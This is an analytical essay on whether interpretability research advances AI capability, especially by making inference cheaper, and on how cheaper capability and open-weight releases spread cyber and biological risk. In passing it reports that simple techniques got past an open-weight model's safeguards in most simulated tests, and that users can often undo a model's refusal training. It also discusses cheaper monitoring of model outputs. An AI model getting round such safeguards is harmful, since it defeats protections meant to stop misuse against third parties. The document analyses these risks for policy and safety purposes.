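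There is less evidence from the period since the transformer. The strongest public case is gated attention. Its best-known version came from a large search, but Bondarenko and colleagues had already reached nearly the same design by studying trained models. One of two researchers who had argued that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models found that argument substantially weaker after reading the Mamba paper, but still gave interpretability only a small share of the credit.

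Interpretability research may influence capability in ways that leave no record. In a later discussion, one participant said that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capability that would not have happened otherwise. Another replied that explanatory research on neural networks had shaped the thinking of many engineers, much as a good linear algebra textbook does. A textbook matters even though it is hard to name a model that exists because of one. The first participant thought the most important intuitions had come from elsewhere. Neither had a way to measure this influence, and someone in the discussion suggested that companies may have useful training methods whose origins outsiders don't know.

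A more fundamental objection is that the poor record shows only that interpretability is still weak. In the 2023 debate, the researcher who wanted to be able to write a model as good as GPT-2 by hand said that current tools had almost no effect on capability because they gave almost no insight into networks. The researcher wanted a tool that would show how AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, chooses its moves, so that someone could write an ordinary program that plays the same way. Such a tool would help with both alignment and capability. The researcher compared this to quantum mechanics, where the same theory is used to build both reactors and bombs.

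Some evidence suggests that interpretability tools are weak. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of annotated lyrics about the field's troubles, refers to the finding that sparse autoencoders do worse than even simple baselines on AxBench. Sparse autoencoders are networks that try to split a model's activations into separate, readable features, and AxBench tests how well a method can detect concepts in a model and steer its behavior. If interpretability researchers struggle to beat simple methods at these tasks, it's not surprising that they haven't beaten engineers at building better models.

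This objection makes the track-record version a poor guide to what much better tools would do. It doesn't show that such tools will arrive or that they would beat working on capability directly. The participant who saw no major contribution so far expected interpretability to start helping with capability as it improved, but noted that detailed understanding had done badly as a research strategy until then. The researcher who compared principled design with its rivals was also describing the situation at the time, and would have been more cautious if interpretability had already seemed to be speeding up capability.

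The weakness of interpretability is much less of an obstacle to making existing models cheaper to run, because that takes less understanding. Nobody has come close to writing GPT-2 by hand, but a plot of attention patterns was enough to reveal attention sinks, and one prompt is enough to locate a super weight. An engineer doesn't have to know what an attention head computes to notice that it never uses distant tokens. If interpretability improves gradually, savings on existing models should appear before better designs for new ones, and the findings so far fit that order.

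The record on costs is therefore harder to dismiss. Software companies adopted StreamingLLM within months, and DuoAttention, RLKV and Goodfire's probes all cut costs in experiments. To extend the track-record version of the reply to costs, someone would have to argue that these savings aren't major or that interpretability wasn't necessary for them.

Both arguments have some force. The savings on running a model are mostly below threefold, and prices fall by much more than that in a typical year. Distillation can save far more and works without knowledge of a model's internals. As for necessity, two quantization methods were protecting super weights before anyone identified them, and trial and error would probably have produced the fix for attention sinks.

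The claim that engineers would have found the same savings anyway is about how replaceable each finding was, not about scale or Sutton's argument, so it has to be supported case by case. Even if it is true, interpretability could still have brought the savings forward by months.

The argument also depends on the definition of interpretability. Someone could exclude Xiao's plots because an engineer made them while fixing a practical problem, but the same rule would exclude the research behind positional encodings, which would weaken Potts's case at the frontier. A fair comparison has to use the same definition for both kinds of spillover.

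### How each version fares

| Version of the reply | Raising peak capability | Making existing capability cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run: understanding loses to scale | Plausible for findings that engineers turn into fixed rules. Weak against general changes, such as gates, that leave more to training. | Mostly irrelevant, because a saving on an existing model doesn't compete with a larger model. Learned savings may replace hand-designed ones. |
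| Fading: scale washes out particular insights | Often right, but gated attention has lasted so far, with a small gain. | Weak as a general claim. A saving lasts as long as the waste it removes, though newer architectures have reduced some of that waste. |
| Track record: no major advance has come from interpretability | Roughly right about public results since the transformer. A poor guide to unpublished work or to much better tools. | Wrong if it means no useful savings. Plausible if it means that the largest savings didn't depend on interpretability. |

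## Whether cheaper capability in more hands is a separate risk

Some dangers depend on how many people have a capability, so an interpretability finding can increase them by making existing capability cheaper, even if it doesn't improve any model. The bitter lesson reply leaves out cheaper capability, which would be no cause for worry if every serious danger came from the best models.

### Risks from the peak and risks from numbers

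Some risks grow with peak capability. A new model might do something dangerous that no earlier model could, or its developer might be unable to control it. Other risks grow with the number of people and organizations that have a capability, because each might misuse it, have an accident or break an agreement.

Suppose n developers have agreed not to train a certain type of model, and each has an independent chance q of breaking the agreement within a year. The chance that at least one breaks it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, the same formula used earlier for repeated attempts at a question. With q = 5%, this is 14% for three developers and 64% for 20, even though the best model is the same in both cases. The formula also applies to misuse and accidents. Real developers aren't independent, since one that sees a rival break the agreement is more likely to do the same.

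Pilz and colleagues expect a coordinated pause in development to work only while few developers can build the models it covers. As training gets cheaper, more developers can build them. A long pause would then need global coordination and strict oversight of computing power, and might still fail.

A risk posed by the most capable model can also become a risk posed by the number of developers able to build one like it. If the leading developer correctly judges that a model would be uncontrollable and never deploys it, cheaper training still lets a less careful developer build a similar one later. A leading developer that slows down to work on safety also gives others time to catch up.

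### Who reaches a dangerous capability first

Most dangerous capabilities probably require high performance, so Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to reach them first. By the time a smaller company can train a model with one dangerous capability, the leader may have reached an even more dangerous one. There are exceptions. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3, and similar specialized models could help someone develop a biological weapon. A leader may also fail to notice what its own model can do until outsiders find out.

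In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time before others can reproduce a new capability the critical period. During this time, the leading developer can warn governments and use its own model for defense, such as finding security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. It can also run far more copies of its model than most attackers could, which helps even when performance has reached a ceiling. Governments can restrict other things an attacker needs, for example by requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

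A better model doesn't always give the defender an advantage. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker one. The leader's advantage is large against an individual but may be small against a state or a well-funded company, and it shrinks as performance approaches a ceiling. Defenders may also need permission to enter sensitive networks or read private messages. If advanced models are hard to control, the leader can't safely rely on its own model for protection.

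Anthropic tried to make use of a critical period in 2026. In April, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and limited access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could also build complete attacks, according to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In the report's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in cybersecurity.

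### How far behind open-weight models are

The diffusion lag is easiest to measure for models that anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open model's score on a broad index to when the open model's parameters became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so it had reached 93 days by December 3. Developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the lag behind the true frontier longer.

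Three other groups have estimated the lag in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an Epoch AI index of cyber tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, used 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. CAISI, a US government testing center, compared GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models. The CAISI figures in the table are the months from the release of the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched to its own release in June 2026.

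| Type of test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General (Raschka, December 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General (Raschka, December 2026) | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| General (Epoch AI, May 2026) | Average of the leaders since January | 4 months |
| General (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cybersecurity (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI, July 2026) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
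| Cybersecurity (Barry, October 2026) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates don't establish whether open models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general. They also vary with the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on those with private data and 4 to 6 months on those with public data. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

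The danger from open models can grow even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap in cybersecurity has broadly held since July, but that open models have become more capable. On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June 2026, after some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had ever seen. Attackers can do more harm when the models available to them are better, even if a steady lag gives everyone else the same amount of time to prepare.

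### Falling prices and capable models at home

The price of using a given level of capability is also falling quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this is about four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing.

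Adamczewski's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) found that the rate at which prices fall depends on the task. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* uses a different measure of cost per task and puts the fall over the past year at about 30-fold.

In an extreme example from *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026), the cost of scoring roughly 75% on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from about $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna in mid-2026. Tabarrok sees such falls as one reason open models are less of a threat than they appear, since proprietary models are also getting cheaper at every level of performance. That may be right about commercial competition, but someone who wants to avoid a company's safeguards has a reason to use a downloaded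 model even if the company's own service is cheap.

Downloaded models don't necessarily need expensive hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from at most a year earlier. Such a model is probably well behind the best open-weight model of its time, which may need many processors, but nobody can monitor or withdraw it.

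### Whether small budgets catch up with large ones

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* argues that if costs keep falling, someone with a small, fixed budget might eventually train a model almost as good as the leader's. It compares a developer who always spends $1,000 with one whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year. *AI* (2026), a research brief on the paper from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, explains the paper's assumptions and what would follow if the argument is right.

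The argument depends on diminishing returns, on shared progress in hardware and algorithms, and on both developers training on the same kind of data. Algorithmic progress alone doubles both developers' effective compute about every eight months. As the gap in loss shrinks, it takes more text to tell the two models apart. If the gap is 0.1, about 46 tokens of ordinary text are enough, on average, to favor the better model by odds of 100 to 1. A gap of 0.001 requires about 4,600 tokens.

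These assumptions may not hold. The leader may keep its best methods secret, or train on data that its own models generate, which could teach a model skills that no human text contains. As the brief acknowledges, a small difference in performance can also decide a direct contest, such as one between an attacker and a defender.

The short lag of open-weight models isn't much evidence for the argument either. Moonshot trains models with trillions of parameters, so the success of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that a well-funded company can stay close behind the leaders, but it is little evidence of what someone with $1,000 could do. The brief also describes rapid convergence among commercial models at a fixed running cost, but calls the data sparse.

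If developers with small budgets do catch up, the leader loses the advantage that makes defense possible, and rules that apply only to the largest developers stop working. The brief suggests using the time before then to work out safety procedures at the large companies. It adds that governments may later have to regulate data, algorithms and research breakthroughs, because limits on chips would not be enough. Such rules could cover some interpretability findings.

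### How far a finding brings access forward

The price trend provides a way to estimate how much a single finding matters. Suppose the cost of a capability starts at c₀ and falls by a factor of r every year, so that after t years it is c₀/rᵗ. Someone with a budget B gets access when the cost has fallen to B, which takes ln(c₀/B) / ln r years. A finding that cuts the cost by a factor of g replaces c₀ with c₀/g, so access comes earlier by

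ln g / ln r years

The time gained does not depend on budget, so it is the same for everyone who is still waiting for access. The table gives it in months for several savings and rates of decline.

| Saving | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 13 | r = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56-fold (RLKV) | 4.9 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 2-fold | 7.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 4-fold | 15.1 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 4.9 |

The right value of r is probably between 10 and 30 for someone who pays for an online service. It is lower for someone who runs open-weight models on a computer they already own, because neither cheaper chips nor competition between sellers reduces their costs. Better algorithms alone cut prices roughly threefold a year, so a twofold saving could be worth more than seven months of algorithmic progress to someone running models on their own computer. Their use is also the hardest to monitor.

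These figures are upper limits if someone else would soon have found the same saving. If another team would have published it d months later, publishing it now brings anyone's access forward by at most d months. People who would have to wait more than d months even with the saving gain nothing. Two teams independently published the same remedy for attention sinks in 2023, so neither publication can have brought access forward by much.

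For a lower price to bring in new attackers, money also has to be what keeps them out. In AISI's tests, a 100-million-token attempt at a simulated attack on a corporate network cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Few attackers who can't afford $46 could afford $23. Halving the price would mainly let the same people make more attempts, about 43 instead of 21 for $1,000.

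A small saving can still make a big difference when it gets a model under a fixed limit. In the 32-layer example model, shortening half the caches cut total memory use from about 32 GiB to 24 GiB. Someone with a 32 GB graphics card could then comfortably fit the model and one long text, which would not have fit before.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of interpretability's share of the whole decline. A 13-fold fall each year compounds to about 2,200-fold over three years. If interpretability had contributed a fourfold saving over that time, a generous assumption given the methods described earlier, its share on a logarithmic scale would be 18%. If it had contributed a 1.2-fold saving, which seems closer to what companies have adopted, its share would be about 2%. Both figures include savings that engineers might have found without interpretability.

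### Hardware, copying and released weights

Hardware progress has a doubling time of two years, so it accounts for only about a seventh of a 13-fold annual fall in prices on a logarithmic scale. A single twofold saving from interpretability would equal two years of hardware progress. But hardware progress benefits every model and task, while a method for shrinking the KV cache mainly helps with long texts and many simultaneous users.

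Distillation can bring access forward much further. In the invented example with three budgets, a strong model's outputs were worth $10 million of training to anyone who obtained them. For the university group, which has $100,000, obtaining them is like cutting the cost of training about 100-fold. If training costs fall threefold a year, the group gets access more than four years sooner, the mid-sized firm about seven and a half months sooner, and the leading company three days sooner.

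Releasing a model's parameters has an even larger effect, because the people who download them don't pay for training. If a model cost $100 million to train and someone needs only $10,000 worth of computation to use it, the release cuts that person's cost about 10,000-fold, roughly as much as eight years at the same rate would. The comparison is crude, because this person could probably have paid to use the model through an online service. But the release also ends the owner's control over misuse, and AISI points out that users can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

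Anyone worried about access therefore has more reason to look at releases and copying than at interpretability. But the effects of releases and interpretability combine. Most of the inference savings described earlier require access to the model's parameters, so outside the leading companies, only people who run open-weight models can use them. Once a model is released, later savings let more people afford to run it and let them do more with it.

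### The case for wider access

Wider access also has large benefits. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. Models that run cheaply on modest hardware make this possible, and none of these people depend on a company that might raise prices or discontinue its service.

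Wider access also limits how much power a few companies can hold. Mozilla compares AI today to the early web, when it says one company tried to control how everyone got online. Publishing a way to make existing capability cheaper gives customers and governments more alternatives to the leading company's products, even if those are somewhat worse. It doesn't necessarily close the performance gap, since the leader can use the method too.

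Some defenders also need open models. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters on the launch of GLM-5.3, describe Z.ai's argument that advanced cyber defense tools should reach open-source developers and small security teams, not only the few organizations that can use a restricted model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI risk organization, considers this overstated because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

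Cheaper inference also makes it cheaper to supervise AI. If a company has a second model check everything its main model writes, and this adds 20% to its costs, cutting the cost of the checks to a quarter would reduce that to 5%. A company that could previously afford to check only a sample might then check everything. But this monitoring works only if someone controls the service, so it doesn't cover a model that an attacker runs privately.

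In cybersecurity, the same drop in cost can favor either defenders or attackers. If searching software for flaws becomes half as expensive, a defender who could afford to search half of its software can search all of it, leaving little for an attacker to find. But a defender who could afford to search only 5% can now search 10%, while an attacker can try twice as many ways into the remaining 90%.

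Attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders found first if the fix reaches users late. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Cheaper searching would not have helped the defenders, who had already found the flaws and would have needed to deliver updates faster.

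In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), a supporter of open models, reconsiders their risks because of a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 that some people called "Black October". Lambert reads the strain on cybersecurity teams as a sign that the system is working, since more people are now finding and repairing flaws. A rise in disclosures isn't enough by itself to show whether attackers or defenders are gaining, because a flaw can be disclosed after defenders find it or after attackers exploit it.

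In biology, wider access may help attackers more than defenders, because a cure can take much longer to develop than a harmful agent. A researcher who makes inference cheaper cannot control whether people use it for crop diagnosis, cyber defense or weapons. Whether wider access is good on balance therefore depends mostly on which capabilities the available models have and how well society can defend against their misuse.

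### Publishing or withholding a saving

Publishing a saving rather than keeping it secret also affects how long defenders have to prepare. In a hypothetical example, the leading company will reach a dangerous capability in 12 months and other groups in 18, which leaves six months to prepare defenses. A new finding would give anyone who uses it access three months sooner.

| Who uses the finding | Leader reaches the capability | Others reach it | Time to prepare |
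|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Everyone | Month 9 | Month 15 | 6 months |
| Only the leader | Month 9 | Month 18 | 9 months |
| Only the others | Month 12 | Month 15 | 3 months |

If only the leader uses the finding, defenders have more time to prepare, but the leader has more power over everyone else and the capability arrives sooner. If only the others use it, peak capability doesn't change, but defenders have half as long to prepare. A method that compresses open-weight models could have this effect if the leader's systems are already efficient and running costs are holding the others back. Someone who checked only whether the best models had improved would miss the added risk.

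Nate Soares supports interpretability research but doesn't think researchers should do all of it in the open indefinitely. He asks them to keep their work private if it could significantly advance the capabilities frontier. They could share it within a network of people from different organizations who promise not to use it for that purpose. In 2023, he thought that the field was not yet close to producing such work, that secrecy would hinder its growth, and that stopping the publication of direct capability research was much more urgent.

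Soares's test concerns frontier capability, so it would miss a method that only makes open-weight models cheaper to run. Members of a network like the one Soares proposes could also promise not to spread methods that make dangerous models much cheaper to run. But many methods save only a little, are easy to rediscover and are useful to defenders, and keeping those private would do the field more harm than good.

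Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, opposed secrecy more strongly in the same period. Nanda thought the choice of research matters more than the decision to publish, because work that would cause harm if published is mostly not worth doing. Nanda also thought that newcomers worry far too much about such harm, and that tracing the indirect effects of basic findings is too hard to be useful. Nanda still thought it worth asking whether a result would directly help capability work without also improving understanding of models.

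Nanda's question can identify work that reduces costs as well as work that advances the frontier. People learned something about how transformers handle long texts from the discovery of retrieval heads, so it would pass. A refinement to a compression method that saves memory but explains nothing new might not. The question doesn't cover who would benefit, though. The same refinement matters much less on a model that can't do anything dangerous than on one that can plan an attack on a corporate network.

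Another participant in the 2023 debate was willing to accept a speedup of roughly this size. They imagined that, after five years of open work, AI capabilities would be six months further ahead than without any interpretability tools, but everyone could look inside their models fairly easily and would do so. They preferred this to having six more months and no such tools. Most single savings in the table would bring access forward by less than six months, but six months is also about how long defenders now have before a new cyber capability reaches open-weight models.
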